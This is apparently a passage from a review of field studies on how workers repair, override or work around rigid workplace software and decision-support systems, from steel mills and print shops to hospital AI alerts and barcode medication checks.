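A computer scheduler calculated the sequence of gaps and turns, reset the rollers after each pass and displayed the thickness at which the slab should go on to the finishing mill. The operator guided the slab with hand and foot controls and could take manual control of the gap between the rollers if necessary.

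Operators often switched to manual control to prevent "turn-up", in which a slab curls into a U or W shape and becomes very difficult or impossible to move through the mill. Recovering such a slab took heavy manual labour, caused delays and did not always work. The way to prevent turn-up was to squeeze the steel hard at critical points. Experienced operators complained that the scheduler took several passes near the end to make a reduction they could make in two, and they thought this caused turn-up. They commonly took over for the last few passes and drove the slab down faster.

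Operators also stepped in to help the next operator. A plate less than three metres long was liable to turn upwards in the finishing mill, and a thick one needed extra passes there, so operators sometimes kept rolling a slab after the scheduler had indicated that it should leave, which set off an alarm. Other interventions protected customers' plates. If a slab had a crack on one side, rolling it in the specified direction would leave the crack along the side of the finished plate and ruin every smaller plate cut from it. The operator could roll it the other way, so that the crack ended up at one end and went into the waste. One operator said this meant making a note, because somebody would ask about it later.

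Operators used what they could see and what they remembered to decide when to intervene. They knew which grades of steel tended to bend upwards, and left off some of the water sprays to keep those slabs hot. They could tell from a plate's dark edges that it was getting cold. One operator allowed for rollers worn hollow in the middle, because it was Wednesday and the plant changed them on Thursdays. Operators also noticed when the computer was wrong. In one incident, the screen stopped updating and the computer still recorded the mill as being at its starting position, so it did not request another slab. The operator had already switched to manual, explaining, "I don't trust it now because I don't know what it's doing."

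The system's design included manual control, so most of these interventions were overrides rather than workarounds. They took place in the open, and at least one kind triggered an alarm. The mill is good evidence that a fixed schedule needs people who can depart from it, but weaker evidence about what happens when software leaves them no way to do so, as in the chemotherapy clinic's imagined ordering program.

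The findings from the mill are also a reason for caution about giving staff more freedom. Less skilled operators followed the schedule rigidly, which could leave the finishing mill with plates of an awkward length or thickness. The most skilled knew when to ignore it and could rescue a slab by doing so. Clarke and colleagues thought that the operators in between were in some ways the most troublesome, because they were willing to override the computer but sometimes lacked the skill or experience to do it well. Allowing everyone to override the computer, or nobody, would have been wrong for part of the workforce.

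Operators also received little information about quality from the shear lines, where workers cut up the finished plates, so someone who had overridden the schedule might never find out whether the plate was better for it. The operators' explanation of turn-up may well have been right. Clarke and colleagues accept that hard rolling at the right moment cured it, though they add that nobody fully understood the process. However, they do not compare how often slabs turned up under automatic and manual control. Even that comparison could mislead, because the people who used manual control most were also the best at handling steel.

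Some of the mill's troubles arose because operators lacked information the plant already had. The computer system showed the manager what kinds of steel were in the furnace and in what order they might come out, but the roughing mill operator did not get this information and had to deal with whatever slab appeared. With advance notice, a less experienced operator could have asked for help with difficult slabs. That would have reduced the need for last-minute rescues without taking away anyone's power to make them.

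### A print shop with a contract to keep

*Workflow From Within and Without* (Bowers, Button and Sharrock, 1995) describes a printing company whose contract with a customer required it to use a workflow system, which is software that orders or records work as it proceeds. The mill operator's skill was visible in the steel, but the print shop's staff also had to make their work appear properly in the computer's records.

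The customer was a UK government department that had outsourced its printing at three sites, one in London and two in the north of England. At monthly meetings, the department checked that the company was delivering the agreed service by inspecting reports from the system, which Bowers and colleagues call PF2. Operators used keypads around the shop floor to record when they began and finished each process, which job it belonged to, and how much material they had used and wasted.

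Before the system arrived, staff had good ways to keep work moving. Jobs sat in trays in order of delivery date, but operators rearranged them. Someone with a digital copier would look for a long, simple job, set it running, and scan the next few documents while it printed. If a customer regularly ordered the same report, staff printed the standard parts before the order arrived. They called across to colleagues or looked up to see who was free. At one northern site, a window separated the shop floor from the counter where a worker called Mary served customers. Office staff gave Mary jobs that she could easily put down, and when the shop floor was busy, staff could pass her more with a glance and a nod.

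PF2 could not record most of this. It required a job number before anyone could record work on a job, so it could not register printing that started before the order came in. It allowed each operator to be engaged in only one process at a time, and each process to have only one operator. These rules made the system's model of responsibility unusually explicit, but the model did not match how the operators shared their work. If three people ran a big job together, they had to choose one to record, and the other two might appear idle. If someone took over a machine during a colleague's lunch, they had to log the work under the colleague's name, and the lunch break disappeared from the record. If the relief operator had spoiled the job, a manager reading the record would have blamed the colleague who was at lunch.

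Entering a job with unusual materials and some waste could take several minutes, and an operator might handle dozens of jobs in a day. A two-copy job took about as long to record as a job of twenty thousand copies. Customers at the counter had to wait while staff typed.

In London, staff made do with features of PF2 itself. They could group small jobs and enter the materials as one total, which the system divided equally among the jobs. This saved time but produced absurd figures. A customer who had ordered two copies could appear to have used as much paper as one who had ordered two hundred, and a job on white paper could show a fraction of a blue sheet. Another feature let operators record a second process as a "labour charge" after finishing it. They had to note the times by hand, and managers got the information too late to follow the work as it happened.

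The northern sites gave up on recording work as it happened. Operators went back to their old methods and wrote the details on each job's paper docket instead of using the keypads. One administrator typed everything into PF2 at the end of the day or the start of the next. The department still got its reports, but they were reconstructed afterwards, and the company lost the live view of production that had been one of the system's attractions.

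The London arrangement seems to have taken more staff time. By the researchers' last visit, staff there had worked overtime every week since the contract began. In six months they had emptied their trays within the working day only once, after PF2 had been out of action for three days. That outage is the closest any of these studies comes to a test of working without the software, and it suggests that the software added to the staff's work. But it happened only once, and those days may have been quiet for some other reason. The weekly overtime is even harder to interpret, because the contract brought new work as well as new software.

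PF2 disrupted practices such as starting a job early or asking Mary for help because the company had to account for its work through the system, and work that did not appear there was hard to charge for. The software did not control the printing machines, so it could not stop staff from doing these things. The argument about automation is usually about software that blocks an action, as the imagined ordering program blocks the nurse. In the print shop, having to keep a record was enough to change how staff worked.

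Bowers and colleagues nevertheless concede that a system like PF2 might be a reasonable solution, provided the company expected the extra work and included it in its price, and both sides avoided unrealistic demands and promises. This seems fair, since a public body is entitled to know what it is paying for, and an auditor could not check a glance at Mary through the window. The northern sites reached a tolerable compromise by giving one person the job of translating between informal practice and the formal record, although nobody had planned or paid for that job at first.

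### How common and how necessary?

Dobson and colleagues conclude from their fieldwork that this kind of behaviour is "extremely common" in complex sociotechnical systems and "fundamental" to their dependability. The evidence is better for the first claim than for the second.

Observers have found people compensating for software in workplaces as different as a hospital, a steel mill and a print shop. Dobson and colleagues add air traffic control rooms and financial institutions. The practice probably extends beyond these sites, but researchers did not choose them at random, and the circle of researchers was small. Half of the team at the steel mill worked at Lancaster University, where Bowers was a visitor in the computing department around the time of the print shop study. Later writing can make the evidence look broader than it is. *‘Colour, it’s just a constant problem’*, another study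 of printing, says that people adapt their work to fit a workflow system, work around it or ignore it, but it refers readers to Bowers and colleagues for examples.

"Common" could also mean that staff in most workplaces sometimes cope in this way, or that staff in a given workplace do so often. The field studies make the first claim believable but offer much less evidence for the second. Clarke and colleagues say that experienced operators "routinely and regularly" overrode the scheduler, but they don't say for how many slabs, and they describe their study as brief and based on relatively few observations. Sommerville does not say what share of the database's errors came from nurses holding beds and what share came from nurses who were busy.

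Randell, Wilson and Woodward (2011) point out that workplace studies usually cover a single setting, which makes it difficult to know how far their findings generalise. They studied, at several sites, how staff handed over patients moving between wards or hospitals, and found that the word "handover" covered practices that differed in both form and content. "Coping" may be as loose a category. A nurse who conceals an empty bed, an operator who uses the manual control and an administrator who types in yesterday's dockets are all compensating for software, but they run different risks and benefit different people. Evidence that one of these workarounds does good therefore does not automatically apply to the others.

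Showing that coping is fundamental to dependability requires knowing how the service performs without it. The mill could have provided a comparison, because some operators followed the schedule and others did not, but nobody measured the results. There is even less basis for comparison at the hospital. The bed manager's search looks essential, because beds would probably have been harder to fill on the worst days if she had trusted the database. But the nurses' practice of holding beds might have improved care overall or made it worse, and the study doesn't show which. The evidence therefore supports Dobson and colleagues' claim that some informal repairs are necessary, but not their broader claim that such behaviour is necessary in general.

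An analyst with only the software's records would draw the wrong conclusions about how people worked. In the hospital's database, a bed that a nurse forgot to release would look the same as one she was deliberately holding. PF2's reports could show one operator working through lunch while two colleagues stood idle, when all three had been working together and the first had gone for lunch. Ethnographers could correct such mistakes because they saw the work and heard people's reasons for it.

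Sommerville calls ethnography the best tool for understanding responsibilities, but admits that organisations will not normally have the time or money for a detailed study. A short one may still be worthwhile. Clarke and colleagues argue that even managers who intend to change how people work should first know what they might lose, so that they can weigh it against the expected gains. If a hospital planned to replace its bed database, a few weeks of observation could reveal that nurses were holding beds and why. To decide whether to let them continue, the hospital would also have to record how long each bed was held, which patients were waiting for it and what happened to them.

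## Field studies and interviews on algorithmic decision support

The argument about workarounds began with software whose rules people had written, such as the print shop system's rule that each process could have only one operator. Much of the newer decision support software uses a learned model, a program that derives its own rule from past examples. Developers train a model to detect tumours on X-rays, for example, by giving it images that doctors have already labelled, and it then classifies new ones. A sceptic could say that rigidity was a fault of older software, and that staff have less to repair when a program can cope with varied cases.

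### Fixed steps around a flexible model

Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* that trained classifiers and hand-written rule systems are inflexible in the same way, because neither can revise its criteria at the moment of decision. A model may fit very complicated data, and developers can retrain it after a mistake. But when a case has a feature missing from the training data, the model classifies it anyway, where a judge or a social worker might stop and reconsider. This describes the classifiers of 2020 better than today's language models, which can take an unusual circumstance into account if a user types it in.

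Whether staff can repair a failure depends mostly on the permissions and required steps the organisation has built around the model, and less on the quality of the model's advice. If the chemotherapy clinic had a model that chose the right drugs and dose for every patient, but the ordering program still accepted orders only from a consultant's login, the nurse could do no more about a missing order than before. A hospital could also put a crude model into a workflow that lets staff ignore it.

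Pääkkönen and colleagues also ask where human judgement goes when an organisation automates. They take their answer from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a state-owned industrial monopoly in France. The monopoly tried to govern everything by rules, but rules could not settle how to repair a broken machine. Only the maintenance workers had that skill, so they became powerful. The rules had moved discretion to the people who could handle what the rules left uncertain.

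The same shift appears in three cases taken from other researchers' work. American judges kept their discretion by ignoring, manipulating or openly criticising computer predictions of reoffending. In Los Angeles, an algorithm ranked homeless people for housing by their answers to a survey. Agencies differed in how they recorded the answers, so the staff who filled in the forms influenced who got a home. On crowdwork platforms, which pay people for small online tasks, software accepts or rejects each piece of work and workers cannot override it, so they ask each other through private channels which answers will be accepted.

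In Los Angeles, the people filling in the forms gained influence over decisions that officially belonged to the ranking system, the reverse of the bed manager's mismatch between influence and answerability. They also judged applicants partly by their attitude, which is hard to defend as a repair. Pääkkönen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases show that discretion can survive automation, but not how often it does or how often anyone benefits.

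### A kidney alert in two hospitals

Acute kidney injury is sudden and potentially lethal damage to the kidneys, which may affect up to 15% of people admitted to hospital in England. In 2015, the National Health Service (NHS) required acute hospitals to use an electronic alert for it. The alert's algorithm compares the level of creatinine in a patient's blood with an earlier result, the baseline, and assigns any significant change to one of three stages of severity. Specialists set the thresholds in advance, so the algorithm is not a learned model, but it does make a judgement about a patient, unlike the clinic's imagined ordering program.

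*Dismembering organisation* (Bailey, Pierides and colleagues, 2020) is a three-year ethnography of the alert's introduction at two English hospitals. The researchers spent 37 days observing and held 49 interviews with managers, doctors, nurses, a pharmacist, patients and relatives. Hospital X linked the algorithm to its electronic patient record, which prompted staff to confirm the diagnosis and then order tests and review drugs by set deadlines. Hospital Y had weaker computer systems, so it employed two specialist nurses to check every alert and tell the ward teams which patients had the condition. The algorithm's limitations caused three kinds of problem, which the hospitals handled differently.

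| Trouble | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The patient record asks staff to confirm or reject the diagnosis | A specialist nurse checks the alert before telling the ward |
| Missed case | Ward staff have to notice it themselves, with help from twice-daily "safety huddles" at the change of shift | The hospital designed its own algorithm to miss nobody and accepted more false alarms |
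| No baseline | Ward staff decide whether to search other providers' records | A specialist nurse judges whether a search is worthwhile and can escalate an urgent case without one |

The cases the algorithm missed were the hardest to deal with at Hospital X. The hospital tested about 200 blood samples a day and expected about 40 to show possible kidney injury. Different people might order a test, take the blood and act on the result. If the algorithm missed a patient, nobody received a prompt, so somebody who knew the patient had to suspect kidney injury and realise that the system had not flagged it. The hospital added kidney injury to the checklist for its huddles, but it had trouble finding people with the time and expertise to lead them. On some wards, staff discussed kidney injury but did not then act promptly.

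Bailey and colleagues call the effort of keeping an algorithm functioning "algorithmic work", and they worry that it takes nurses away from caring for patients. Algorithmic work is hard to separate from care. A nurse who checks whether an alert is right is doing algorithmic work, but she is also finding out whether the patient's kidneys are failing. The worry applies better to a nurse who telephones other hospitals for an old blood result that only the algorithm needs.

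At Hospital Y, the two nurses clearly had causal responsibility for checking alerts, and managers could see whether they were overloaded. But the arrangement was fragile in Sommerville's sense, because two people cannot cover every shift. At Hospital X, time stamps let managers check how quickly staff responded to an alert, but nobody in particular was responsible for deciding whether to look for a missing baseline. Bailey and colleagues ask who could answer for a preventable death at Hospital X if the algorithm had missed the patient. They fear that a legal inquiry would reduce the staff's care to a list of time-stamped prompts and overlook the algorithm.

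The algorithm applied known thresholds, and Hospital X held the huddles partly because it knew the algorithm could miss patients. The national bodies that required the alert and the managers who designed the prompts could fairly be held responsible for that risk, so this is not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described.

The comparison seems to favour Hospital Y, but the evidence for its process is thinner. The researchers observed there for only nine days and relied mainly on interviews and conversations with the two nurses and others involved in the programme. They use hypothetical scenarios to describe the nurses' options when a baseline was missing. They also state that Hospital Y's algorithm eliminated missed cases, but they give no count, and the system would not record a case it missed. The article does not compare patient outcomes, so Hospital Y may have had clearer responsibilities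 without being safer.

Very little of this was a workaround, because the prompts, huddles and specialist nurses were all official. Hospital Y in effect turned an informal repair into a job. Bailey and colleagues cite another evaluation of kidney alerts, which reported that irritated clinicians found ways to bypass them. That is closer to a workaround, though it helps the ward when the alarm is false and endangers a patient when it is true.

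### Making sense of a mark on a mammogram

Hospital X's prompt reduced the check on a diagnosis to a yes-or-no choice. Bailey and colleagues assume that anyone able to read the blood results would probably give the same answer. Agreement is harder to reach when the evidence is an image.

Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022), in *Holding AI to Account*, draw on three of their earlier ethnographic studies of breast cancer care. One followed radiologists in the UK screening programme, where two radiologists independently read each mammogram before the programme decides whether to recall the patient. Another followed meetings where specialists from different disciplines agree on treatment. The third followed a trial of decision support that placed prompts on mammograms to draw attention to particular features.

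A 2003 report on that trial, quoted by Procter and colleagues, argued that a prompt does not by itself prove there is a lesion. The reader must "repair" what the machine shows by working out whether the mark corresponds to something a competent colleague would also find suspicious. This repair is a required part of the radiologist's job and does not depart from any procedure. It also differs from the nurse's repair in the chemotherapy clinic, because the radiologist must interpret the software's output, whereas the nurse supplied an action that somebody had forgotten.

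Procter and colleagues complain that developers usually design explanations of AI for a single user. Clinicians also have to justify their decisions to colleagues and to the organisation, and they use the AI's explanation as part of that justification. Procter and colleagues distinguish a formal account, such as a written explanation that stays the same in every situation, from a situated one, which a speaker fits to the listener and can rephrase if the listener does not follow. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model, seems closer to a formal account. It might satisfy a radiologist but not help her answer a surgeon who asks why she discounted a shadow next to the highlighted area.

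A clinician who has to answer for a decision therefore needs both the power to accept or reject it and something to say in its defence. This point does not depend on the age of the technology, but the fieldwork is about two decades old and may seem dated. Procter and colleagues answer this concern by arguing that people in hospitals will still have to account for themselves to one another, whatever the software. They are surely right, but the old trial cannot show how today's radiologists treat a deep learning system that is more accurate and harder to interpret.

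### Drivers who apologise for the route

Shucle is a ride-pooling service that Hyundai Motor Group runs in South Korea. Its software assigns passengers to shared vehicles, sets the route and the order of stops, estimates arrival times, and updates all of these as new requests come in. The drivers are employees. Passengers can rate each trip, and their ratings contribute to the driver's evaluation.

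In *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers, five in Sejong and eleven in Paju, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The paper appeared in October 2026 but describes practices from 2022 or 2023, because the interviews took place 18 to 22 months after the service began in those cities in 2021.

The drivers described four practices. They looked out for trouble before any passenger complained. One reported watching the passenger in the rear-view mirror once a detour appeared on the screen. They apologised for delays they had not caused. They offered explanations for decisions the software had not explained to them, for example that another passenger had joined or that this was the most efficient route overall. They also changed how they carried out the software's instructions, by taking shortcuts or letting people off near the designated stop. One driver who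 had fallen behind admitted, "I just start speeding to make up for the lost time."

Only the shortcuts, unofficial stops and speeding are workarounds in the sense used here. Watching and apologising are extra work that the job description omits. Improvised explanations are harder to classify. They avoid conflict, but the driver has little access to the system's reasoning, so the passenger may be misled about why the car turned round.

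These frictions arose when the software was working as intended. A route that is efficient for the group can be bad for the passenger dropped off last. The conflict resembles the one over held hospital beds, but a Shucle driver cannot favour one passenger without the others noticing.

The service also provides some evidence about learned models. Its software uses live demand and historical patterns and adapts to each new request, but the division of duties stays fixed. The software makes the decisions, the driver carries them out and the passenger blames the driver. A more flexible program would not change this, and one that revised the route more often might mean the driver had to apologise more often.

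The passenger who rates the trip is an authority in Dobson and colleagues' terms, but has too little information to assign blame fairly. The passenger can see the driver but not why the software chose the detour. The operator's logs may show that a driver left the route but not why, so a favour to a passenger can look like disobedience. Drivers therefore risk a bad rating if they follow the software and a reprimand if they do not.

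Sohn and colleagues describe speeding as a personal risk that drivers take to make up for delays, but passengers and everyone else on the road share that risk. Speeding makes late arrivals less frequent and a serious crash more likely, so a passenger's on-time arrival is not enough to count it as a successful repair.

The researchers did not ride with the drivers, and they found some of them through managers at the site. The admission of speeding is believable because it was against the driver's interest. The accounts of patience with angry passengers deserve more caution because they make the speakers look good. The study does not measure how often any of the practices occurred. Sohn and colleagues sensibly present their idea as preliminary.

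### Workarounds for AI and workarounds with AI

An office worker with some programming skill can change what goes into a language model, whereas a driver cannot alter the routing software. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from a university through autoethnography, in which researchers study their own experience. The only participant is a co-author who worked on the project and drew on field notes and old emails.

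The project was supposed to let non-technical staff use Microsoft Copilot to ask questions in ordinary language about a staff development fund. The fund's transaction log was heading for more than 35,000 rows a year in one faculty alone, more than the model could take in at once. The author therefore wrote a script that combined and summarised the data into short reports, and gave those to Copilot instead.

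Getting the organisation's support seems to have been harder than the programming. The author describes a manager who publicly questioned the author's job title, and a senior leader who insisted that the project must cost nothing and go through central approval. Bureaucracy delayed the project for months until a senior academic intervened. The author eventually took it to academics in other faculties and a research centre.

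The author put effort into the workaround and lost professional standing because of it. The staff who were to use the system also took on a risk, because if the script left out a category of spending, Copilot could give a fluent answer from incomplete totals, and a user without technical knowledge would be unlikely to notice. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the script was shadow IT, a system outside the organisation's official governance, and that it reinforced the dependence on technical help that the project was meant to remove.

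The account comes from one person, who is careful to present the managers' motives as perceptions. A manager might have had good reasons for wanting central control of a tool that handled staff spending, including uncertainty about who would maintain the script if its author left. A model that could reliably process the whole log would make the script unnecessary, but the question of who should approve the tool would remain.

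In this case, Copilot was part of the planned system and the workaround repaired it. An employee can also use AI as the workaround. For example, a nurse whose hospital has a slow record system might paste a patient's notes into a public chatbot to get a discharge summary. In both cases the IT department is unaware of the workaround, but the university knew that Copilot would be answering questions about the fund and could have tested its answers. The hospital would not know that a chatbot had drafted the summary, so it could not check for the chatbot's typical mistakes, and confidential notes would have left its control.

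The nurse would also be in a worse position if something went wrong. By signing the summary, she would take responsibility for a text whose origin the record concealed, and the hospital could truthfully say it had never approved the tool. She might reply that the hospital had left her no practical way to finish on time. That would be a reason to examine the record system, but would hardly excuse her if she had not checked the text. The evidence about the Copilot script, the kidney alert and the mammogram prompts does not show how common such covert use is, or whether it helps.

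### What clinicians say about answering for AI

Most clinicians expect to be held responsible for what happens when they use AI, though many think others should share that responsibility. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, spoke to 40 people in one NHS trust in the English West Midlands, 25 individually and 15 in focus groups. Most were clinicians and the rest were developers and administrators, though the paper gives two different breakdowns of their roles. Of the 40 participants, 28 thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share it.

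Those figures add up to 51, so at least 11 people held both views. Kiener would see no contradiction in that. Dividing the blame is harder. One doctor, who signed the treatment orders, asked how much blame would fall on the developers if the AI's advice was wrong. Another, who used a program that reads chest X-rays, feared that patients would blame the doctor if the program recommended an invasive test that proved unnecessary.

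An administrator said that staff logged every AI recommendation and whether anyone overrode it. But clinicians worried that the trust's process for investigating serious incidents did not include the AI's audit logs. An investigator might then know what the doctor did but have no record of what the software advised. This would make it difficult to apply Sommerville's rule about when blame passes to the designers of a procedure.

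*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health workers at eight institutions between November 2025 and February 2026. A psychiatrist expected to be liable, as the clinician of record, for following bad advice from the AI, and said Jordanian law did not settle whether the hospital or the software company would be liable too. A cardiologist thought overriding the AI was no safer, because if the patient did badly and the AI had been right, people would ask why the doctor had ignored it. The doctor would still bear the responsibility if the AI had been wrong.

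The cardiologist's complaint is relevant to workarounds because software can let staff override it when they are afraid to do so. They would then have less power in practice than they have formally. Fear may also lead staff to disregard the AI. Many participants said that, without clearer rules on liability, they would keep to conventional practice whatever the AI recommended. This would protect patients from bad advice but also deprive them of good advice.

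An intensive care nurse said that she could not easily object to a doctor's order based on the AI's advice, even if she thought the order was wrong. "Nurses carry risk but not authority," she said. The hierarchy she described is much older than AI, but AI may add a second opinion on the doctor's side that the nurse cannot judge. An oncology nurse in the same study said that she could not evaluate an algorithm independently and would have to trust the hospital's approval of it.

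Seventeen of the 22 participants worried that AI could be wrong while appearing confident. A surgeon explained that a junior doctor's mistake usually shows, perhaps in an examination left undone or an uncertain voice. Informal repair depends on somebody noticing the mistake. If a learned model's bad advice looks the same as its good advice, colleagues have fewer clues that they should step in. This may be a more serious problem for learned models than inflexibility, though the study did not test the surgeon's fear.

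Some of the Jordanian participants had used AI or other digital decision support, while others were imagining using it, so Abu Assab and colleagues treat their findings as perceptions rather than a record of routine use. The British participants all had some exposure to AI at work, but their accounts were also self-reported. A senior nurse in the British study said that she would want to check a serious AI warning against her own judgement. She may well do so, but an interview cannot establish what she does at the end of a long shift. Nouis and colleagues also admit that putting junior and senior staff in the same focus groups may have discouraged dissent.

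Studies of trust in healthcare AI have often relied on what people say. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 empirical studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of the 57 that measured trust in AI, some using more than one method, 41 asked people to report their own trust. Only 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode a recommendation, and six checked whether people trusted the AI when trust was warranted. Strong and colleagues conclude that the literature cannot show how far stated trust differs from actual reliance.

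Accountability has been tested even less. It came up in 27 of the 140 studies, 13 of which held that the clinician remains responsible. Two noted the difficulty that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly shape decisions for which clinicians remain formally responsible. Strong and colleagues describe a mismatch between responsibility and control, much as one would expect from the argument about workarounds. But agreement among 13 papers about who should be responsible is not evidence that the arrangement is fair or protects patients.

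Where researchers did watch people at work, they found a lot of checking that efficiency figures can leave out. The review describes long fieldwork with hospital specialists who use AI to suggest codes for patients' records. The specialists treated the suggestions as a rough draft, which they checked and corrected, and they remained fully responsible for the result. In other studies, clinicians spent time resolving cases where they disagreed with the AI's output, dealing with false positives, and explaining the AI's behaviour to colleagues or patients. A hospital that counts only the time the software saves will overstate the benefit, and may then leave staff too little time for the checks they need to make to answer for the results.

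## Counts of workarounds and overrides in hospitals

Fieldwork can show that staff depart from a procedure and why, but seldom how often. Researchers have tried to count departures in hospitals that use barcodes to check medicines, where the software logs every scan and an observer can see whether a nurse scans.

### Scanning at the bedside

In a typical barcode system, the nurse scans her badge, the barcode on each medicine and the one on the patient's wristband. The software compares them with the prescription and alerts her if the patient, drug, dose, route or time is wrong. This check is the last chance to catch an error before it reaches the patient.

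Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give medicines, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, helped one hospital list the ways its process could fail, and analysed a month of logs from four hospitals. They checked hospital policy before counting anything as a workaround.

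The researchers found 15 types of workaround. Seven left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, nurses did the steps in the wrong order, recording a dose as given before the patient had swallowed it. The other seven changed a step or added one. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes and clipboards, or wore them on their sleeves, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Some scanned one packet several times, assuming the other packets held the same tablets. Others muted the alarm to avoid disturbing patients. Depending on the workaround, the patient could get the wrong drug or dose, or another patient's medicine.

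Koppel and colleagues also identified 31 probable causes, most of them technical or organisational. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered some medicine barcodes and made them unreadable. Some computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and took the scanner inside, where they could not see alerts on the cart's screen.

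In the month covered by the logs, nurses overrode the software for 10.3% of about 308,000 doses. They overrode the patient check on 4.2% of the roughly 142,000 occasions when they gave medicine. Each time, the nurse recorded the dose without a matching scan and gave a reason.

These figures don't measure the rate of workarounds, as Koppel and colleagues acknowledge. A nurse with a torn barcode has to use the override, which is not evasion. But when a nurse scans a copy of the patient's barcode on the doorframe, the log records what looks like a proper check. Some of the workarounds that most undermine the system are therefore not counted.

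For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues had three trained pharmacy students accompany nurses in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the students were recording. The students saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of 5,793 medication administrations. The most common kind was a departure from the basic procedure, such as not scanning at all.

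The Dutch figure is about six times the American one, but the two studies counted different things. The students compared what they saw with each hospital's own procedures, so nurses at a hospital with more required steps had more chances to depart from them. They also counted cases where the patient had no barcoded wristband, which may not have been the nurse's fault.

The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high with six or more patients to a nurse as with five or fewer (plausible range 2.9 to 10.8). Odds differ from percentages, so if nurses used a workaround for half of all doses on the better-staffed shifts, odds 5.6 times as high would mean about 85% on the others. Workarounds were also more common in the evening than in the morning. Nurses with more than two years' experience did not differ significantly from newer ones.

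The nurse's badge records her name with every dose she gives, but managers decide how many patients she has. A hospital that responds to a high count of skipped scans by disciplining individual nurses may be blaming them for its own staffing decisions.

### The case against workarounds

A barcode check exists to catch mistakes that the nurse has not noticed. Her confidence that she has the right patient is a poor reason to skip it, because she would feel just as confident if she were wrong. This is a serious objection to the idea that skilled staff know when a rule does not matter. It applies most strongly to nurses who know their patients well. Debono and colleagues cite studies in their 2013 review in which nurses on long-term wards were more likely to skip the identity check or scan a substitute wristband.

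A workaround can also cause an error that the record doesn't show. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, explain that scanning can prevent errors only if the nurse works with one patient at a time and completes every check before giving the medicine. A nurse who prepares and scans medicines for several patients together may scan one patient's wristband but give that patient another's tablets, and the record will still show a successful check.

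Repeating a workaround makes its danger harder to see. In one year of logs from four hospitals, Koppel and colleagues found 23,828 alerts that apparently led staff to change what they were doing, or nearly four for every 1,000 checks. If each of those alerts caught a real mistake, a nurse who never scanned would miss about one mistake in every 250 checks she skipped, and even that mistake might not harm the patient. She could easily conclude that the scan was a formality. Debono and colleagues found that senior staff pass workarounds on to junior staff, who may not realise that they depart from the procedure. A junior nurse may then copy the shortcut without the knowledge that once made it fairly safe.

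Workarounds can also hide faults from the people who could correct them. The same review describes midwives in two British hospitals who secretly gave breastfed babies bottles of artificial milk at night, against policy. They called this a "special" cup feed because the policy allowed cup feeds. If the policy was wrong, the people who wrote it would not have learned that from the name. The review also cites research on nurses who, to protect their reputation for competence, took problems to close colleagues rather than to whoever could best correct the cause, so the next nurse met the same problem.

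In the American hospitals, however, Koppel and colleagues report that the causes of workarounds were "neither rare nor secret". Staff reported them frequently, committees discussed them and the software companies knew about many of them, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. Managers can know that wristbands become unreadable and still leave nurses to cope, perhaps because the nurses cope so well.

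Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) analysed the Dutch observations in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* and found some evidence of harm, in that workarounds and medication errors tended to occur together. (They put the share of administrations with a workaround at 66%, rather than the later paper's 62.7%.) It is unclear how many of those errors the workarounds caused, since a nurse with too many patients is probably more likely both to skip a scan and to make a mistake. The students had instructions to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to. That is reassuring, but they may have missed some errors, and 5,793 doses are too few to rule out a rare disaster.

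There was even less evidence in 2013, when Debono and colleagues found only a few studies that had measured any consequence of workarounds, such as the cost of nurses' time or injuries to staff. Most studies proposed likely effects without testing them. More of the studies stressed harm than benefit, but counting researchers' opinions cannot establish whether workarounds do more harm than good. The objections to barcode workarounds are stronger than that literature suggests, because it is easy to see how a copied barcode defeats the check.

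### Effects on safety, effectiveness and efficiency

Some researchers have counted workarounds and also judged what each one does. Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, studied a large Dutch university hospital that had introduced a new record system in 2015. They observed and interviewed 31 doctors, 13 nurses and three clerks, and recorded about 200 hours of video with a camera facing the screen.

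They traced the workarounds to 15 reasons, including not knowing how to use a feature, wanting to look at the patient instead of the computer, and finding that the software lacked the right option. They then rated the potential effect of the most prominent workarounds on patient safety, on the effectiveness of care and on efficiency. Where the effect was unclear, they consulted others, such as the software's developers and quality assurance staff. The ratings for the 49 workarounds they list add up as follows:

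| Rating | Patient safety | Effectiveness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Worsens | 25 | 27 | 30 |
| Negligible effect | 20 | 17 | 11 |
| Undecided | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The efficiency column shows that most of these workarounds took extra time rather than saving it. Doctors wrote notes on paper while examining a patient and typed them in afterwards, or drew graphs by hand because the software could not draw them. The one workaround that improved safety was also slow. A doctor who was unsure whether she had filled in an order for an allergy test correctly asked a colleague to check it later, and the patient had to go home and telephone for an appointment.

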